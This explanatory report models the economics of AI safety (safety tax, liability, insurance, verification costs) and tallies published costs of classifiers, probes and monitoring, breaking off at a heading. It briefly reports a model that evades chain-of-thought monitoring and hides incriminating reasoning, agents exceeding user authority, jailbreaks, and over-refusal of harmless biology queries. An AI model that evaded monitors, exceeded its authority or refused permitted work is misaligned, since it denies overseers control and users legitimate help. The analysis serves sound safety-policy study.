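# Whether economic incentives can make unsafe AI deployment unprofitable

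## What decides whether an unsafe AI deployment is profitable?

Economic incentives for AI safety are the costs, payments and penalties that make it more or less attractive for a company to release an AI system with adequate safeguards. A company that releases a risky system collects the revenue, while part of the harm from an accident falls on other people. The release can therefore be profitable for the company even when its total cost to society exceeds what it brings in. Proposals to change the company's calculation include cheaper safety techniques, cheaper ways to check what an AI system has done, more expensive computing power, legal liability and insurance.

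An AI deployment is unsafe if it omits available safety measures that would cost less than the harm they would prevent. By this definition, a release can be risky without being unsafe, because removing some risks would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Economic pressure can make an unsafe deployment lose money, or it can leave the deployment profitable but make the safe version earn more. The second often takes far less pressure.

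### External costs

An external cost is harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. Helbling's *Externalities*, written for the International Monetary Fund, gives the usual example of a polluting factory. The owner weighs revenue against wages and materials but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner paid for everything. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. Ronald Coase responded in 1960 that polluters and their neighbours could bargain with each other instead, but this requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and no hidden information. Those conditions rarely hold for AI accidents. Future victims of a fraud or cyberattack do not know who they are, so they cannot negotiate with the developer beforehand.

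The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists this mismatch among the market failures that make AI risk hard to manage. It says companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Its example is a system that lets users make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the harm, and the product's price does not reflect it. The report also says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with such harms, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

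### The safety tax

A safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe one. The computer scientist Paul Christiano brought the term into use in an August 2019 talk. He used "alignment" to mean that an AI system robustly tries to do what its user wants, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the two men in the same way. In a 2017 essay now on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky proposed that a responsible project to build advanced AI would need at least 50% longer than a project cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. He based this on analogies such as space probes and secure operating systems, not on measurements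 of AI projects.

Machine-learning researchers now often use the term narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that a model loses when developers train it further on safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the complexity of implementing a technique, and predicts that developers will adopt techniques more readily when both the performance loss and the complexity are low. The broad sense is more useful for a question about profit, because a firm cares about delay and expense as much as test scores.

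In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. He converts lost performance into money by counting the extra computing needed to make up for it. For example, if a safer model matches a less safe one only when it produces two answers to each request and the user gets the better one, running it takes twice as much computing, and the performance tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative, if training a model to be safer makes it more useful.

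LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, the system loses all of its performance when it is aligned. Most of the argument is about cases in between. For these, according to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano thought the way forward was either to get developers to pay the tax or to reduce it.

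### One firm's choice

A firm that has built an AI system can release it with or without safety measures. Let V be the revenue from a year of unsafe deployment and c the cost of running the system for that year, including computing. The measures reduce revenue by a share δ, through refused requests, weaker performance or a later launch, and raise running costs by a proportion m. The safety tax is then δV + mc. m also includes the one-off cost of developing the measures, spread over the years of use.

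Let pᵤ be the probability of an accident during the year without the measures, pₛ the probability with them, and H the loss if an accident happens. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss, so it is pᵤH in the one case and pₛH in the other. The firm pays for only a part of it, the priced share of harm ℓ. A firm with ℓ = 0 pays nothing for accidents, and a firm with ℓ = 1 pays for all of the harm on average. The year's profit is:

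- unsafe deployment: V − c − ℓpᵤH
- safe deployment: (1 − δ)V − (1 + m)c − ℓpₛH

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the condition under which **safe deployment earns more than unsafe deployment**:

δV + mc < ℓ(pᵤ − pₛ)H

The left side is the safety tax, and the right side is the part of the prevented harm that the firm would otherwise have paid for. The first line alone gives the condition under which **unsafe deployment loses money**:

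ℓpᵤH > V − c

The second condition does not include safety costs, so cheaper safeguards can make safe deployment more profitable but cannot turn an unsafe deployment into a loss.

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, a firm has revenue of 100 and running costs of 40. Safety measures lose it 2% of revenue and add 5% to running costs, so the safety tax is 2 + 2 = 4. They cut the yearly chance of an accident that does harm of 1,000 from 2% to 0.5%, which lowers expected harm from 20 to 5. Because the measures cost 4 and prevent harm of 15, deploying without them is plainly unsafe. But they are profitable for the firm only if 15ℓ is greater than 4, which requires ℓ to be above about 0.27. Below that, the firm will leave them out.

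Unsafe deployment is still profitable even at full liability, where the firm expects to pay 20 for accidents out of a margin of 60 and keeps 40. It would lose money only if damages exceeded three times the harm. If an accident instead does harm of 4,000, safe deployment becomes the better choice at an ℓ of about 0.07, and unsafe deployment loses money once ℓ passes 0.75.

| Priced share of harm ℓ | Unsafe profit, H = 1,000 | Safe profit, H = 1,000 | Unsafe profit, H = 4,000 | Safe profit, H = 4,000 |
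|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 56 | 60 | 56 |
| 0.10 | 58 | 55.5 | 52 | 54 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 53.5 | 20 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 52.25 | 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 40 | 51 | −20 | 36 |

At ℓ = 1 the first condition becomes δV + mc < (pᵤ − pₛ)H, meaning that the measures cost less than the harm they prevent. This is true of every unsafe deployment by definition, so a firm that paid for all expected harm, and judged it correctly, would always do better to take the measures. The second condition can fail even at ℓ = 1, because a system can earn enough to pay for all the accidents it causes and still make a profit.

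### Which lever moves which term

| Lever | Term that changes | Effect in the example with H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safeguards | δ and m fall | Halving both lowers the threshold for safety from 0.27 to 0.13; unsafe profit stays the same |
| Cheaper checking of AI work | m falls; pₛ falls too if the firm checks more | With pₛ at 0.1%, the threshold is 0.21 |
| Dearer compute | c rises | Doubling c to 80 raises the threshold to 0.40; unsafe deployment only breaks even at full liability |
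| Customers who prefer safe systems | δ falls and can turn negative | If buyers pay 2% more for the safe system, it wins at any ℓ above zero |
| Liability | ℓ rises | Safety wins above 0.27 |
| Insurance | A premium replaces ℓpᵤH or ℓpₛH | The effect depends on whether the premium differs between safe and unsafe firms |

A higher compute price reduces the profit margin on unsafe deployment, but it also makes safeguards that run on compute more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers and finds that a higher compute price can raise or lower safety, depending on how safety and performance each respond to spending.

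Customers have the most influence on whether unsafe deployment is profitable when they are the ones at risk. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if customers know exactly how dangerous a product is, the firm has the right incentive even without liability, because they will pay less for a riskier version. The price they will pay for an unsafe AI system falls by the amount they expect to lose from using it. This incentive doesn't account for harm to outsiders, who aren't buying anything, and it weakens when buyers misjudge the risk.

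Whether insurance preserves the incentive to deploy safely depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can observe the safeguards, it charges the safe firm 5 and the unsafe firm 20 at full liability, which preserves the incentive. If it can't, and charges both 20 for complete cover, safe deployment earns 36 and unsafe deployment 40, so the firm drops the safeguards even though it is legally liable for all the harm. This is moral hazard, taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. Shavell notes that insurers in this position typically sell partial cover, which leaves some of the loss with the insured firm.

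ℓ is the probability that a firm is held liable multiplied by the damages it then pays as a share of the harm. If victims can identify the responsible firm only one time in three, and courts then award exactly the harm, ℓ is one third. Courts would have to award three times the harm to raise ℓ to one. In Shavell's notation, a firm that faces liability with probability q should pay 1/q times the harm when it is found liable.

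### Private profit and the total

Private profit is what the firm keeps. Aggregate surplus is the value of its output minus all costs, whoever bears them. If we measure that value by revenue, which understates it where customers would have paid more, the surplus equals the profit the firm would make if it paid for all the harm (ℓ = 1). With the larger accident (H = 4,000) and a firm that pays for 5% of the harm, unsafe deployment earns the firm 56 and safe deployment 55, so it chooses the unsafe one. Outsiders bear expected harm of 76, so the surplus is −20. The deployment is profitable for the firm but harmful on balance, and with the safeguards it would have yielded a surplus of 36.

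With the smaller accident, the same firm still chooses unsafe deployment. This still produces a surplus of 40, but safe deployment would have produced 51. Banning the system would eliminate the surplus entirely.

So whether risky deployment becomes unprofitable is a poor test of a policy. A levy on compute that raised the firm's running costs from 40 to 100 would make unsafe deployment unprofitable at any ℓ. But safe deployment would also lose 7, even before accidents, because the safeguards use the more expensive compute too. The firm would then release nothing, and society would lose a system that was worth 51 with its safeguards on. Some useful deployments lose money even without a levy, so a loss doesn't prove that an activity is harmful. Research, as Helbling points out, often benefits people who never pay the firm that did it.

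The law-and-economics literature distinguishes care level, which is how carefully a firm carries out each unit of an activity, from activity level, which is how much of the activity it carries out. The distinction comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives a formal version. A firm spends x on care each time it acts, and an accident doing harm h then happens with probability p(x). The best level of care, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h. In the AI example, that sum is 20 without the measures and 4 + 5 = 9 with them. If the firm acts z times and gains b(z), the best amount of activity is where one more unit brings in exactly x\* + p(x\*)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains.

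Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident it causes, so it chooses the right levels of both care and activity. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. It therefore takes the required care but expands too far, because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. It keeps expanding until one more unit of activity brings in only x\*, the cost of the required care.

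Suppose the firm could launch its system in many countries, with different revenue in each but the same running costs and the same risk of an accident that does harm of 1,000. A safe launch adds to the surplus if 98% of revenue exceeds the 42 in running costs plus the 5 in remaining expected harm, so revenue must be above about 48. Under a negligence rule, the firm can ignore the 5, so it also launches in countries where revenue is between 43 and 48, and each of those launches does more harm than good. If damages are instead three times the harm, the level at which unsafe deployment becomes unprofitable in the original example, the firm stays out of every country where revenue is below about 58, including those between 48 and 58 where a safe launch would have been worthwhile.

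### What the calculation leaves out

Unlike the single firm, real developers have rivals. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays release for testing can lose market share to a less cautious competitor. If the safeguards send a further tenth of revenue to a rival, δ rises from 2% to 12%, the safety tax rises from 4 to 14, and safety is more profitable only if ℓ exceeds 0.93. Most of that loss is a transfer between companies, but the developer counts it like any other cost. Competition can also encourage safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of a language model and several firms that build services on it. In this model, competition generally leads the service firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because the service firms do not pay it for the full benefit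 of its investment.

The calculation also treats pᵤ, pₛ and H as known numbers, but nobody knows them for advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, and that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in use. Small errors in these estimates can change a firm's decision. A firm that puts the chance of an accident without safeguards at 0.9%, when it is really 2%, believes that the measures prevent only 4 in expected harm. Because they also cost 4, full liability would give that firm no reason to adopt them.

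Profitability also depends on how much the firm can lose. A firm that cannot pay the damages it might owe is judgment-proof, and it disregards any damages beyond its assets. In the example, any firm with less than about 267 to lose prefers to go without the safeguards, whether an accident would cause 1,000 or 100,000 in harm.

Finally, the people who run AI companies may want things other than profit. A chief executive who would give up 5 in profit to launch first in effect raises the safety tax from 4 to 9, and the threshold for ℓ from 0.27 to 0.60. But one who would give up 5 in profit to avoid releasing a system without its safeguards will install them even if ℓ is zero.

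## How much do safety measures cost AI developers?

The example above assumed that safety measures cost a firm 4% of its revenue. Developers have published enough data to test that assumption for a few measures. Automated filters against dangerous requests now add about 1% to the cost of running a large model, down from almost 24% in early 2025. There is little data on the costs of delay, restricted access, safety staff and lost customers, and any of these could cost more than running the filters.

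### Extra computing

The best-documented measure is the classifier, a smaller AI model that reads the traffic to and from the main model and blocks what looks harmful. In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers. They were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a random sample of real requests to Claude.ai that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference, the computing a model uses to answer requests, compared with running Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to below 5%.

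A year later the company had a much cheaper system. While a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In their final system, the probe reads everything, and a separate classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic. They compared four designs:

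| Design | Computing (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

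The 1% figure is from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which estimates it for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run, because the separate classifier costs the same whichever model it is used with.

There is weaker evidence that the cheap system also protects better than the 2025 design. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the cheap system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the 2025 design. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found three or four, so some of the improvement may be luck.

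In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks among the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They note that having a comparably capable model read every exchange could double the cost of the service. Their probes performed about as well as a language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the uncertain ones, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, counting both missed attacks and false alarms, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The tests covered only inputs, not the model's answers.

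Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, appears to be more expensive. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began checking everything the model did with tools for outside customers, looking for misaligned behaviour such as exceeding the authority the user gave it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost as significant but gives no figure.

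### Wrongly refused requests

A filter that blocks harmless requests makes the product worse. Sharma and colleagues ran 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations with and without the 2025 classifiers, which enforced rules about chemical weapons only. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. An early prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of traffic.

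Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for its 2026 system, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, on which the new system ran in the background without affecting users. The 87% drop is relative to the 2025 refusal rate of 0.38%, which came from different traffic and a different set of rules. In the table above, the 2025 design refused 0.073% of real requests, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third.

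Refusals also affect some users more than others, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. Most people never ask about toxins, but a biologist may do so every day. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows the same unevenness. When its safeguards are triggered, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes higher rates in two outside tests. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis recorded the switch on roughly 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions, and Vals AI, another firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology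 and cybersecurity questions. A customer loses less by getting a weaker answer than by getting none, but nobody has published an estimate of what the difference is worth.

### Delay, restricted access, staff and lost customers

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 and refined the filter afterwards. It could have waited for more precise filters, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that this would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". In August the company reported that a new filter had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still switches to that model for questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gives no figure for the sales it loses by restricting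 access.

If a delay eliminated the first four weeks of a model's one-year sales period, the developer would lose roughly 7.7% of that year's revenue. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the previous model in the meantime, and larger if they moved to a competitor and stayed there.

Most of the cost of safety staff is also undisclosed. Outside testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to defeat the prototype of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, and Anthropic paid them a total of $95,000. Salaries are presumably a much larger expense. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reports about 5,300 employees in September 2026 but gives no separate count for safety. If a tenth of them worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, they would cost $530 million a year, or about 1.5% of the previous twelve months' revenue.

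Customers can also object to a safeguard's conditions. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customer data for 30 days, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this rule overrode earlier agreements to keep none. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that discards each exchange after checking it will miss the pattern. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic dropped it in September after what *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes as pushback from enterprises. A replacement, due later in the autumn, will keep the data in storage that the customer controls.

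The filing does not show how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to around 45% in the third, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for the slowdown, along with unpopular Claude models, strong competition from Astra and possibly a seasonal dip.

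### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor can read this text for signs that the model is about to do something it should not. The developer has to pay for the computing that runs the monitor. To keep the text informative, the developer may also have to give up training methods or model designs that would improve performance but make the reasoning harder to follow.

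OpenAI's overview of Astra calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core research goal, but does not estimate how much doing so reduces performance. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway, noting that it violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said monitorability "has no good substitute now", Transformer reported.

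Leike's method converts lost performance into the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a model with readable reasoning needed twice the computing to match a model without it, the measure would double running costs, making it about a hundred times as expensive as the 2026 classifiers. If the model needed 5% more computing, the measure would be about five times as expensive as the classifiers.

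### What share of harm would make each measure pay?

Safe deployment earns more when δV + mc < ℓ(pᵤ − pₛ)H. The table uses the earlier revenue of 100, on the assumption that each measure prevents expected harm of 15 and that revenue falls in proportion to the share of requests refused.

The running costs of 40 used earlier may be too high for a leading developer. Business Standard, citing unnamed people, reports that Anthropic told investors its gross margin was 85%, which implies that serving customers costs at most 15% of revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports a far larger total bill for computing and infrastructure, $10 billion on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, but that presumably includes training and research. The table shows both levels of running costs.

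| Measure | Safety tax, c = 40 | Required ℓ | Safety tax, c = 15 | Required ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers (m = 23.7%, δ = 0.38%) | 9.9 | 0.66 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 2026 classifiers (m = 1%, δ = 0.05%) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Probe plus Gemini Flash (m = 2%) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Monitor as costly as the model (m = 100%) | 40 | above 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Fable 5 safeguards, if 5% of revenue is lost | 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.33 |
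| Four-week delay, if the sales are lost | 4.6 | 0.31 | 6.5 | 0.44 |

The Gemini row assumes that a full monitor doubles running costs and that the combination costs a fiftieth as much as the full monitor. It excludes revenue lost to false alarms. The Fable 5 row is close to a worst case for the safeguards' direct effect, since users still receive an answer, but it excludes losses from customers who leave altogether. The delay row subtracts the running costs that the firm saves while it waits.

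On these figures, a firm that expects to pay for only 3% of the harm would have a financial reason to use the 2026 classifiers. For the 2025 version, it would have had to expect to pay for 26% to 66%. If the model costs 40 to run, a monitor that costs the same would not be worth buying even for a firm that paid for all of the harm, because it would cost 40 to prevent 15 in harm. Deploying the model without that monitor would not be unsafe deployment as defined here.

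The prevented harm of 15 is the least well supported number in the calculation, because developers measure how many attacks a classifier stops, not how many disasters it prevents. If the 2026 classifiers prevented expected harm of only 1, the required ℓ at running costs of 40 would be 0.45. With running costs of 15, the classifiers cost 0.2% of revenue, which is about $140 million a year for a company the size of Anthropic. If that company pays for a tenth of the harm, the classifiers would need to prevent at least $1.4 billion in expected harm a year for it to break even.

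The calculation also helps show how much money is at stake in the data-retention dispute. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $170 million, while a 1% overhead on the computing that serves customers would cost about $25 million for the same quarter. A safeguard that drives away one customer in a hundred can therefore cost several times as much as one that runs on every request.

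### Cheap measures that leave risks in place

The safety tax is sometimes low because engineers have found a better method. The 2026 classifiers use 3.5% as much computing as the 2025 design on the same kinds of weapons questions, with no sign of weaker protection. A developer that already has the old system would switch to the new one even if it didn't have to pay for any harm its AI caused.

Other measures cost developers little because they do little about the most serious risks. In *BioFirewall*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, but it refused none of the toxins either. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and Sonnet 5 refused 83%, but both also refused harmless sequences. The lowest figure for the 2025 classifiers, 0.38%, came when their rules covered only chemical weapons. Dropping the 30-day retention rule brought back customers. But until the replacement is ready,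 eligible companies can use Fable 5 with no retention, which rules out the detection across sessions that Anthropic had called necessary.

Kramár and colleagues write that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Filters for weapons questions also do not address an AI agent that exceeds its authority while doing ordinary work. OpenAI's monitoring of tool use does address this, and the company calls its cost significant. The 1% figure is therefore the cost of one kind of protection, probably one of the cheaper kinds.

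### How the tax could change as AI improves

The cost of adequate safety also depends on how capable the technology is. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes this relation with a safety tax function, which gives the investment in safety S needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability C. If C and S both stand for total past investment in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, the safety tax at that level is the ratio S/C.

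The shape of the function depends on the problem. Some problems have a lasting solution. Once builders had fire-resistant materials, for example, they could use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. S then levels off while C keeps rising, so the tax falls. In computer security, each new technology creates new weaknesses, so S has to keep growing. Many problems combine the two, with a period of heavy spending followed by a smaller permanent cost.

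Suppose developers have spent a total of $10 billion on capability and need to have spent $1 billion on safety, a tax of 10%. When total capability spending reaches $100 billion, the new systems are dangerous in new ways, and the required safety total rises to $40 billion, or 40%. By $1 trillion, researchers have solved the main problems and a safety total of $60 billion is enough, a tax of 6%. Developers that could always afford a 10% tax would still spend too little on safety when the required tax was 40%. Cotton-Barratt expects AI's safety tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability.

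He adds that safety is a matter of degree, so there is a separate curve for each level of risk that people are willing to accept. The curves lie close together for a well-understood problem, where a little more spending greatly increases safety, but they may lie far apart for AI because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

The published overheads are consistent with either a falling or a rising safety tax. The cost of classifiers for weapons questions fell sharply within a year. But Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic responded with broad blocking and data retention that it had not needed for earlier models. Overheads measured on today's models also cover only running costs, while the total tax includes all the research behind the safety measures, so a classifier that adds 1% to running costs does not show that the total tax is 1%.

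### Concentrating the spending

Even a very expensive safeguard may be affordable if a developer uses it only where a mistake could be catastrophic. The safeguard could be repeated checks by several AI models, a slower model that developers have examined more thoroughly, or human review. If all actions initially cost the same and the safeguard makes a share f of them k times as expensive, total costs rise by a fraction f(k − 1). With f = 0.1% and k = 100, the increase is 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. In the example with running costs of 40, the safety tax would be about 4, and the measure would break even at an ℓ of about 0.26 if it prevented the full 15 in expected harm.

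This argument depends on the developer being able to identify the dangerous 0.1% before the actions happen. Existing screens select far more than that. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system flags about 5.5% of traffic for a second check. If each flagged exchange cost a hundred times as much, the total cost would rise by 545%. To keep the increase within 10%, the developer could make each flagged exchange only about 2.8 times as expensive. Anthropic can flag this much traffic because the probe's flags don't lead directly to refusals. A higher threshold for flagging would select less traffic but miss more dangerous cases.

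Missed cases limit the benefit. *Exstill* (2026) points out that in a two-stage system, the stronger classifier checks only what the cheaper one flags. If the first stage misses half of the critical actions, the second can prevent at most 7.5 of the 15 in expected harm, however good it is, and the required ℓ doubles to about 0.53.

In biology, it can be hard to select which requests need expensive safety measures. Researchers who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and Anthropic notes that the makers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. A request from such a researcher can look the same as one from somebody planning an attack, especially if the attacker is capable and tries to disguise it. Misuse spread over many sessions is even harder to select for these measures, because there may be no single action that warrants them.

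The assumption is more realistic when an action is dangerous because of the access it requires, rather than the intention behind it. Companies already let only a few employees make payments from the firm's bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request. A developer could similarly allow only a heavily checked AI agent to transfer money, change a critical database or deploy a new model. The developer would not need to guess which requests were critical, because no other agent would have permission to carry them out. It would still have to make sure that agents could not get around the restriction, which would also not prevent them from giving harmful information in an ordinary answer.

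## What happens when checking AI systems becomes cheaper?

A company can check whether its AI's work is correct and harmless before using or selling it. When these checks become cheaper, the company will buy more of them only if the errors would have cost it money. Regulators and auditors can also check whether the company took the precautions it should have, and as this becomes cheaper, a company that skips safeguards is more likely to get caught. In both cases, companies may respond by giving AI many more tasks, so total harm can rise even while each task becomes safer.

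### A model of verification costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from a difference in what limits the two costs. More computing makes it cheaper for AI to do a task, while checking the result takes the time of experienced people, who are scarce. The model arranges all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and gives each task i two costs:

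- cost to automate: c_A(i) = i/K
- cost to verify: c_H(i) = w·t(i)/S

K is the amount of computing, adjusted for the knowledge available to train on, and w is the wage of a human worker. S is the experience of the people who check. The feedback time t(i) is how long an error takes to appear, which is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. A higher S lowers the cost of checking because experienced checkers can spot a problem before it appears.

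A company automates a task when c_A is below the wage w. It can afford to verify the result when c_H is below a verification budget B, the most it will pay to check that task. The two thresholds divide work into four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify (c_H < B) | Too expensive to verify (c_H ≥ B) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate (c_A < w) | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate (c_A ≥ w) | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

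Companies still automate tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone because the savings are immediate, while any harm comes later and often to somebody else. The model measures the misdirected output as X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the volume of AI work, s is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and τ is alignment, the degree to which unverified work still follows human intentions. Suppose an AI does 10,000 tasks, people verify 7,000 of them, and τ is 0.9. Then 3,000 tasks go unverified, and 300 of those go wrong. If more computing power doubles the volume to 20,000 and people verify only the same 7,000, 1,300 go wrong. These failures look like good work until the feedback time has passed, so they accumulate unnoticed.

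Two feedback effects make this worse over time. When AI takes over routine work, junior staff get less practice, so S falls and verification becomes more expensive. Alignment also decays when AI can do more than people can verify, unless people keep working to maintain it.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate approaches 100% as computing grows without limit, while the share people can verify depends on experience and budgets. Less practice lowers the long-run level of experience. Larger verification budgets, more training or faster feedback each raise the verified share or leave it unchanged. But these results follow almost directly from the two cost formulas, which are assumptions. The model also assumes the wage, the budget, the rule for how alignment decays and that automation reduces practice, and it is not fitted to data.

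Some of the conclusions depend on these choices. In one extension, experts' wages rise faster than their skill at checking, so more experience makes verification more expensive, the opposite of the main result. The rule for alignment decay also depends on the difference between the share of tasks AI can do cheaply and the share people can verify. If both shares are 60%, the difference is zero and the model predicts no decay. But if only half of the automated tasks are verifiable, 30% of all tasks are automated and people can't verify them.

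### Why checking stops when nobody charges for harm

Catalini and colleagues only sketch the part of their model that links checking to profit. In it, a company chooses its verification budget to minimise the cost of checking plus what it pays for misdirected output. The price it pays for that output, ℓ, plays the same role as the priced share of harm in this report. As ℓ approaches zero, so does the company's gain from preventing harm, and its verification budget falls to the minimum feasible level.

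An invented example shows how quickly this happens. An unchecked AI system causes expected harm of $20 million a year. Checks cost $1 million per unit, and v units reduce the harm to $20/(1 + v) million. The company minimises v + 20ℓ/(1 + v), so it buys √(20ℓ) − 1 units, or none if that is negative. The table also shows its choice when checks cost half as much.

| Priced share of harm ℓ | Spending on checks | Remaining harm | Spending at half price | Remaining harm at half price |
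|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 14.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

At full price, the company stops checking when ℓ falls to 5%. Halving the price lowers this threshold to 2.5%. Cheaper checking therefore helps most when the company already pays for some of the harm, and does nothing when it pays for almost none.

The predicted collapse in verification also depends on leaving revenue out of the calculation. In Catalini and colleagues' fuller profit formula, a company's output rises with the share of work it verifies. With that term included, a company with ℓ = 0 would keep checking as long as the extra verified work earned more than the checks cost. Verification then collapses only where customer pressure is weak, because buyers misjudge the risk or outsiders bear it. The prediction is therefore more plausible for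 a security flaw that surfaces two years later than for a fault that customers notice within a day.

Companies can also use AI to check AI cheaply, with some automated monitors adding only about 1% to running costs. But the checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI makes 100 serious errors, of which human reviewers would catch 80, and the company believes an AI checker would catch 90. If the checker catches only 50 because both systems miss the same things, replacing the reviewers raises the number of errors that get through from 20 to 50. Catalini and colleagues assume that this overlap is large but do not measure it.

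### Does human review keep up?

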